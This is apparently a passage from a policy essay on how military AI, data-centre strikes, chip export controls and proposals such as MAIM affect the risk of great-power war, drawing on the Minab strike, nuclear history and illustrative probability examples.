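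The error seems to have begun years earlier. The United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and wrote a note, but nobody saw it because it sat in a system that did not communicate with the others, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. CNN's sources describe a different failure, saying that officials seeking "expediency" ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

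People disagree about how much Maven is to blame. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the story, which says that an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly names reliance on Maven as one contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*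 (September 2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target because its data are seven years old, and a hurried officer can then approve the recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing practice.

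AI could also help catch the errors, for example by comparing every site on a list with recent satellite images. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It is too early to know whether this works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

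In a war between great powers, a mistake of this kind could cause escalation as well as civilian deaths. If one target in 200 were wrong, a day with 1,000 strikes would include five mistakes, and in China one of them could hit a nuclear command post. Striking a correctly identified target could also be dangerous. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an AI system that put DF-26 launchers at the top of its target list would be recommending an attack on part of China's nuclear deterrent. Chinese leaders might not believe that the United States meant to destroy only the conventionally armed missiles.

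### Less time for political decisions

In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They argued for several days before Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left time for the bargain that ended the crisis.

Faster targeting makes such delays harder to get. Leaders cannot consider 1,000 targets one by one, so they approve whole categories in advance, and a strike with large political consequences may go ahead without their separate review. The enemy's leaders, who could lose most of their missiles within a day, have to decide in the first few hours whether to use them. An offer sent through a neutral government may take two days to get an answer. By then the military situation has changed, and the person who could have accepted the offer may be dead.

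Cooper said in March that AI was helping American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That was an advantage against Iran, but a nuclear power that expected to have no time to react would have a reason to fire early or to automate the decision to fire.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it could not stop American and Israeli aircraft from reaching their targets. China would jam, deceive and shoot down many of the sensors that a system like Maven needs, so the pace of the first day in Iran is a poor guide to the pace of a war in the Pacific. American leaders might also choose to go more slowly against an enemy that could destroy their cities. They did not face that choice in Iran, so the war there gives no evidence of what they would do.

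### Data centres as targets

Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. On 1 March, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. It also cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

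Amazon divides its computers in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes knocked out two. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payment services, and Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). It is hard to identify a military response to these strikes in particular, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran.

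Data centres are large, easy to find and hard to protect from cheap drones. Iran treated them as fair targets even though they served banks and shops. American companies own many data centres outside the United States. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might see one of these as a safer target than anything on American soil, and they could misjudge how Washington would respond.

Attacking a data centre in peacetime to slow a rival's AI would be a much bigger step than Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran was already under heavy attack and had little to lose, whereas a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a war. The Gulf strikes also interrupted commercial services, which is easier than setting back a research programme whose models and staff are elsewhere. They are therefore weak evidence for MAIM, the proposal that states deter bids for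 AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the American think tank CNAS, still calls on Washington to assess whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first.

### Smaller wars as testing grounds

Great powers also learn from wars they are not fighting. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, August 2026). In Ukraine, a system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last stage of flight. New versions of such weapons now take months rather than years, because each side sees immediately what works.

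Lessons from the war in Ukraine spread to other countries and armed groups. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran's Shahed drones are tested in Ukraine, and the results help improve weapons that later reach the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

All this could make a great-power war more likely. If the new weapons favour the attacker, each side has more reason to strike first, and if they shorten the time for decisions, a crisis is easier to mishandle. The competition is also part of a hostile rivalry, the setting in which arms races have been most closely associated with war.

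But the war in Ukraine may point the other way, since cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed tank attacks, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less attractive. Kempkey and colleagues also cite Paul Scharre's argument that military AI is not a true arms race, because spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending did in earlier ones. Much of the investment might have happened without Ukraine's example. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the effect on great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", which seems about right.

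Smaller wars can also draw great powers in directly. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 led the United States to put its forces on higher nuclear alert. Today a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines, and India and Pakistan are now backed by rival great powers. Kempkey and colleagues treat the risk as a chain of four steps, all of which have to happen: a small war begins, great powers take opposite sides, the pressure builds, and attempts to de-escalate fail.

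They put no numbers on this chain, but an invented example shows where AI might matter most. Suppose a small war has a 20% chance of drawing in great powers on opposite sides, their involvement has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous confrontation, and leaders have a 95% chance of defusing it. The chance of a great-power war is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If faked videos and faster weapons cut the leaders' success rate from 95% to 90%, the risk doubles to 0.2%. Better early warning could instead raise the success rate. States use proxies partly so they can deny involvement and step back, so cheap AI weapons might increase outside interference more than they increase escalation.

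### Why the chips come from Taiwan

The Nvidia computers in Lancet drones are small and easy to buy. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of much more powerful chips, and most of those come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

Nvidia designs chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, which began in 1987 with help from Taiwan's government, has more orders for advanced chips than any other foundry. Revenue from those orders pays for factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and the work gives its engineers more practice at reducing defects. Suppose a silicon wafer holds 60 large chips and costs $18,000 to process. Each working chip costs $600 if half of them work, but $375 if 80% do. A newcomer with the same machines would start closer to $600 per chip, and customers would have little reason to switch.

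TSMC's factories also depend on foreign suppliers. The machines that print the finest chip patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and need its engineers and spare parts. So an army that captured a factory undamaged probably could not keep it running for long.

### What the United States tightened in November 2026

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies have got around this partly by renting. A company in Shanghai can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chips entering China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect three days later and makes several changes:

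- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.
- Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions.
- Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies with American headquarters.
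- Foundries have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not one of the restricted kinds.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks. Neither statement mentioned Taiwan. President Trump also treated chips as a problem to manage. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

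### Do export controls provoke or restrain?

China has more to lose from invading Taiwan if it can buy Taiwanese chips. Suppose those chips are worth 6 units a year to China in peacetime. An invasion has a one-in-ten chance of capturing the factories in working order, which would be worth 10 units a year, and otherwise destroys them. On average, China would get 1 unit a year in chips after invading, so it would lose 5. If export controls cut the peacetime value to 1, China would lose nothing in chips by invading.

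In this example, the controls have removed one of China's reasons to avoid a war, but they haven't given it a reason to start one. China would still suffer all the other harms of a war and could expect no more chips than before. The damage to American AI companies could be such a reason, because they rely on the factories far more than Chinese companies do under the controls. If China were losing the AI race, a war that destroyed every factory might still improve its position relative to the United States. Losing the factories also slowed American companies in the Intelligence Rising games.

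People who think export controls provoke war often point to Japan. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil on which Japan's armed forces depended. Japan had enough in storage for perhaps two years, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor and went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The precedent is worrying because a government that already wanted territory chose war over watching its strength run down. But Japan could repair a captured oilfield and pump oil from it, while China could not count on running a captured chip factory. China also makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and using a chip doesn't consume it as using oil does, so China's leaders don't face a date after which they cannot fight.

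Supporters of controls argue that with less computing power, China will have weaker military AI and less hope of a quick victory. Controls also give Washington a way to protect its lead without force, which Burdette and Demelash found the leading state may be tempted to use too. But if controls widen the American lead, Chinese leaders may expect their position to weaken every year and decide that it is better to act soon.

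The record so far suggests that controls of the present kind do not provoke an invasion. The United States has had them for four years, and China has responded with trade measures and by building up its own industry. But Chinese companies could rent and smuggle chips throughout that time, so nobody has yet seen how Beijing would respond to effective controls. The November rule may bring that test closer. A sudden and complete cut-off would be riskiest, because it would most resemble the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Slow tightening gives China time to adapt and leaves Washington with restrictions it can relax in return for concessions.

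America's dependence on Taiwan also affects the risk of a great-power war. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. As more production moves there, the United States has less to lose if Taiwan falls, and China may be less afraid of American intervention. If, for example, this raised the chance of an invasion from 5% to 8% but cut the chance that American forces would fight from 80% to 50%, the chance of a war between the two powers would still be 4%, though the people of Taiwan would be in more danger.

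## The argument that the response decides the outcome

Washington can tighten its chip controls slowly or all at once, and the risk of war may depend on which it chooses. Some researchers believe something similar about AI as a whole: whether it leads to catastrophe or to a very good future depends more on how people respond than on the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a detailed case for a view like this. They describe the biggest decisions that AI will force on people as forks in the road, and think people can prepare for many of them now. Applied to great-power war, the argument has four premises:

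1. Advanced AI makes both much worse and much better outcomes possible.
2. The same capability can lead to war or to shared gains.
3. Which of these happens depends on what people choose to do about racing, sharing, verification and restraint.
4. People must make some of these choices before the technology matures.

### What each premise needs

The range of outcomes widens only if AI changes the world a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that each year human research effort grows by less than 5%, while the useful thinking that AI models can do grows more than twentyfold. They expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade once AI does as much research as people do. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, extreme outcomes are less likely and governments have more time to correct mistakes.

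A capability can lead to either war or peace only if its peaceful use is practical. Two countries might program their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way that each could check, while a single country could use the same technology to make a threat it could never withdraw. Other capabilities are more one-sided. The ability to find every hidden missile submarine, for example, has no obvious peaceful use that would outweigh the danger.

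The premise about choice needs the most support. It holds only if leaders have real alternatives, those alternatives lead to different results, and luck does not outweigh the difference.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some choices can't wait. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. Early rules can last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has. And a deal to share the benefits of superintelligence is easier to reach while nobody knows who will build it first.

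Suppose superintelligence will create 100 units of wealth, and the United States has an 80% chance of controlling all of it and China a 20% chance. Suppose also that each extra unit matters less than the one before, with the value of wealth equal to its square root. A guaranteed 20 units is then worth about 4.5 to China, compared with 0.2 × 10 = 2 for a 20% chance of getting all 100. For the United States, 80 guaranteed units are worth about 8.9, and an 80% chance of getting all 100 is worth 8. Both countries would therefore do better by splitting the wealth 80–20 than by gambling on getting all of it.

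If America's chance rises to 95%, its gamble is worth 9.5, and it will demand more than 90 units. Once it has won, it has no reason to share. The opportunity therefore shrinks as the race goes on and disappears at the end. But a government that cares mainly about power over its rival may not value a guaranteed share so highly.

### How AI could make war less likely

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that war becomes less likely as incomes rise. They also argue that people with more to lose will give up more to avoid a disaster. If AI could make every country many times richer, fighting for a slightly larger share would make little sense.

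Growth could also widen the gap between countries. In one of their simplified examples, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a step ahead. If the economy behind has size e^(t²) at time t, the leader has size e^((t+1)²). The leader is therefore e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 3 times at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. Both countries get much richer, but the one behind has good reason to fear the other. Growth would also do little to settle who should govern Taiwan.

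AI might make it easier to monitor an agreement without exposing other secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that could exchange secret information, report only the deal they had reached and forget everything else. An AI inspector could similarly examine a data centre and report only whether it found a violation. But each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and neither would accept one its rival had built alone.

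AI could also help by improving judgement in a crisis, although language models have given inconsistent advice in experiments. Leaders could come to trust an AI forecaster with a long record of accurate predictions. But MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models. Leaders also often choose advisers for loyalty, and might ignore unwelcome predictions or advice from an AI.

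New ways to make binding commitments would probably help most, because preventive war happens when a rising state cannot bind itself to restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two states and that both states could inspect. Such an agreement might last forever, even if both sides came to regret it. The AI that makes a reliable promise possible may also shift the balance of power, and a frightened rival might attack before it is built.

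### The risks of choosing to race

The choice that matters most may be whether to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, warns the United States of three dangers:

- Being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.
- War. A race encourages countries to automate nuclear decisions, makes the balance of power harder to judge, and raises fears that it is shifting.
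- Loss of control. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it carefully, so a race rewards the least careful developer.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two, and it becomes more likely as the number of projects grows. If ten teams each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead with it.

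Leopold Aschenbrenner argues the opposite, that a country with a healthy lead would have time to slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. There is also reason to doubt that the lead would be long enough. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

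Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and think Americans, including technology companies with a vested interest, have promoted most of the talk of a race. If they are right, the US and Chinese governments still have room to choose. But the public evidence is weak, because if China were racing, its government would have good reason to hide it.

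### Nuclear weapons as a test

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of the argument, because the technology stayed while the rules around it changed.

The first attempt at new rules failed. In 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating over its control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Roosevelt came away mainly thinking Bohr might be a security risk. By March 1946, a group that included Robert Oppenheimer had written a detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous nuclear plant, and spread the plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on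 openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Baruch told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with all bombs destroyed within three months of a treaty.

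Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, saw that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the deal. In December ten countries voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The UN commission on atomic energy closed in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on an online forum.

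A fairer proposal would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Success might have required very different conditions, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength. This failure is evidence against the claim that the response decides the outcome, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case.

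The hotline was a much smaller change. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The next year Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing. Nobody can show that it prevented a war, but it removed a known cause of misunderstanding and required very little trust.

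The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed more. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 2026 there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason. Bombs are also expensive, American alliances protected countries such as Japan and West Germany, and Washington pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their programmes. Like the treaty, the alliances and the pressure were choices that governments made.

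The treaty may have succeeded where Baruch's plan failed partly because it protected both superpowers' positions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that a plan that locks in one country's technological lead will look unfair to that country's rivals. An AI agreement that froze the American lead would have the same weakness as Baruch's plan.

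### The part luck played

In October 1962 a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. A fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, but nobody had designed a system to ensure that someone like Arkhipov would be aboard.

Suppose the Cold War included 20 such moments, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of getting through all 20 without nuclear war would be 36%. If better rules had halved the danger each time, it would be 60%. In this example, the response would have mattered a great deal, but a world with good rules would still have had a 40% chance of nuclear war, and a world with bad rules could, with luck, have had the same history as ours. The response is therefore better described as changing the odds than as deciding the outcome. Rendall and colleagues add that decades without nuclear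 war have made governments complacent about the risk that deterrence could fail.

Faster change would leave more to luck. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the past century running ten times as fast. In that history, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that he and the others would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

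### Do governments really have a choice?

One objection is that competition leaves governments too little choice. No world government protects a state that holds back, so a cautious state loses influence to a reckless one. Eventually, the powerful states are the ones that took risks, whatever most leaders wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that trade-offs between safety and growth can reward the most reckless countries. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this view well, since both superpowers wanted the bomb and got it.

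But competition did not rule out restraint. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, although each feared falling behind, and the agreement lasted 30 years. Governments can also make restraint easier, in many game models, by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. This argument is weaker if AI offers a larger advantage than nuclear weapons did. Once a nuclear arsenal can survive an attack and retaliate, expanding it adds little strategic value, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having.

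A different objection is that the technology itself determines the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few ordinary materials. Inspections and hotlines would do little to prevent catastrophe there. Humanity was lucky that real bombs needed rare materials and large factories. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive and hard to hide, with AI weapons, which may be neither.

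The late Cold War offers some evidence for this. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and allow intrusive inspections. In the same decade they failed to ban anti-satellite weapons. Many ordinary spacecraft could also attack a satellite, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors looking inside American spacecraft. The rivals were the same in both cases, so the technology probably explains much of the difference. Military AI is more like anti-satellite weapons, because it can look identical to civilian AI and has uses throughout an economy and its armed forces.

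Governments can influence some of these features. They can fund defences against weapons that do not yet exist, and slower development would give them longer to react. The largest training runs still need big data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that happens, today's best means of verification will stop working. A treaty can change what a rival gains by racing, but it cannot reveal a hidden system, so this objection seems more serious than the one about competition.

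### Recognising a good response in time

Even if the response matters, leaders may not know which response is good. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had built the bomb. General Groves of the Manhattan Project, usually obsessed with secrecy, supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped Soviet scientists. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto. His critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, since if a country broke the treaty the others could go to war with or without a vote.

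Experts disagree just as sharply about AI, including whether a faster race would be safer and whether chip controls restrain China or provoke it. If people can identify the right response only afterwards, telling a president that the response decides the outcome does not help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that would be useful in many possible futures and have little downside if AI progress stalls. They compare this to buying home insurance before there is smoke. The hotline was such a measure, since it was worth having whether the Soviet Union was aggressive or merely frightened. Deciding whether to race is different, because either choice could be disastrous if it is wrong. Even when good forecasts exist, leaders may not know which to trust. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years,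 which was much closer to the truth than Groves's estimate of up to 20 years.

### What evidence would help

The argument could become impossible to test if "the response" includes everything that people do. A fair test would hold the technology fixed, change the rules and see whether the outcome differs.

Trials of inspection could provide some of this evidence. One team could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre, and another could try to find it without learning how the owner's models work. If the searchers repeatedly failed, that would strengthen the view that the technology decides the outcome. Governments' behaviour would help test the objection about competition. Competition would look less powerful than its theorists suppose if a country with a rival only months behind accepted limits that hurt its own interests and that others could check. Their view would gain support if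 every agreement collapsed as soon as one side pulled ahead.

Researchers could also run crisis games that varied the rules and the speed of AI progress separately. They might get results like these invented ones:

| | No hotline or inspections | Hotline and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| AI matures over ten years | War in 30% of games | War in 10% |
| AI matures over one year | War in 60% of games | War in 55% |

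In this example, the response affects the outcome a great deal when progress is slow and very little when it is fast. Reliably detecting the difference in the top row would take about 60 games per cell, or 240 in total. The 43 Intelligence Rising games are far too few, and their designers did not set out to separate the effect of the response from the effect of the speed of progress.

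## Strategies proposed for avoiding war over AI

The main proposals for avoiding a war over AI are based on different assumptions about what would cause one, and they sometimes recommend opposite policies. For example, supporters of one strategy want countries to leave their data centres open to attack, while supporters of another want countries to protect them as well as they can.

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI programme into three groups:

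- Denial. The country makes an attack unlikely to succeed, either by protecting its programme or by disabling the attacker's weapons first.
- Punishment. It threatens to do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth.
- Reassurance. It makes peace more attractive, so that its rival has less reason to attack.

The same methods could discourage a country from using AI to dominate others. Its rivals could wreck the attempt, threaten to punish the country, or offer it a better alternative.

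### MAIM: deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They think a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that no promise would reassure its rivals. The rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and a lead of a few months might become impossible to close.

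They argue that the threat of sabotage is already real because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to bury, on fragile supply chains and on companies with poor security. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has less reason to make one. MAIM is part of a broader plan that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

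The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference up to open attacks on facilities. Starting low gives the other government a chance to stop and negotiate. Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable:

- Governments discuss in advance which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
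- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance.
- They develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a country would act before its rival had attacked anyone, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In Mueller's terms, MAIM is mainly denial, because it makes the rival's project fail.

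Denial alone may not deter much. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and stopping at 0, and would lose 10 if sabotage wrecked its project. If sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so the government races. Sabotage would have to work more than 91% of the time to deter it. But if its rivals also offered it a deal worth 20 to stop, a success rate of 73% would be enough.

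MAIM therefore depends on what rivals offer as well as what they threaten, and the obvious offer is a joint slowdown. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably be willing to limit its own projects.

### Doubts about MAIM

The threat may not be believable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND critique that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. The critique also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which rivals would feel pressure to act early because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block the attack.

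Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can easily miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come from any of a dozen or more companies working at many sites, and faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because information about a rival's progress may also help the spying country catch up.

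Both false alarms and missed attempts are dangerous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. If it missed a real attempt, it would do nothing. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is secretly rushing to build superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies notice 90% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only 27% of their alarms would then be real. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 0.5%, 79% of alarms would be real.

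For IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so its leaders may not see the threat.
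- China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). It might instead fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying.
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). It might instead move its AI work underground and carry on.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States does not back down. On these numbers, two in five sabotage campaigns that delayed American AI would leave the two countries in open confrontation. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much of MAIM's risk depends on whether the United States would back down.

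Delaney separates the prediction from the question of whether MAIM would be good. Someone might accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think humanity will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence without one, but would not if they think nuclear war would be the worst outcome or that AI is fairly easy to control.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these objections describe the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened governments to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that an escalation ladder both sides understood would at least give some warning.

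They also say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter every country. A country that raced anyway would have to spend time and money protecting itself, which would slow it down. If its rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, it might choose safer ones. They accept that some red lines would be vague, but think vague threats can work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. In most projections, fully automated AI research would also take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

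Their point about existing dangers is fair, since states bombed nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, long before anyone designed a doctrine for attacking AI. But a doctrine can make attacks more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want governments to become more alert to superintelligence and more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence.

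The reply is weaker on how to interpret security measures and how to attribute sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would consider a rival belligerent if it hardened its projects and refused to be transparent, but a company worried about thieves would take many of the same precautions. They say MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. But the victim will still want to know, and a failed training run could be caused by China, a criminal gang or a software bug. A wrong guess could start the kind of war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. They also compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but the bombing of Iran left inspectors knowing less about that programme than before.

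### Threatening to retaliate

A country could try to deter sabotage by threatening to punish it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

Mueller points out that punishment would cost the United States little, because it already pays for armed forces able to fight China. Punishment should work best against large attacks. Crippling the whole American AI industry with missiles would take an operation too large to hide, and China would have to fear a nuclear response.

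Smaller attacks are harder to deter. No president is likely to risk nuclear war over a fire at one data centre, and the United States cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. A precise red line makes a threat more believable, but the rival then knows how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. He therefore sees the ability to trace attacks as clearly worth having. Small attacks tend to do less damage, though, so a rival gains less from them.

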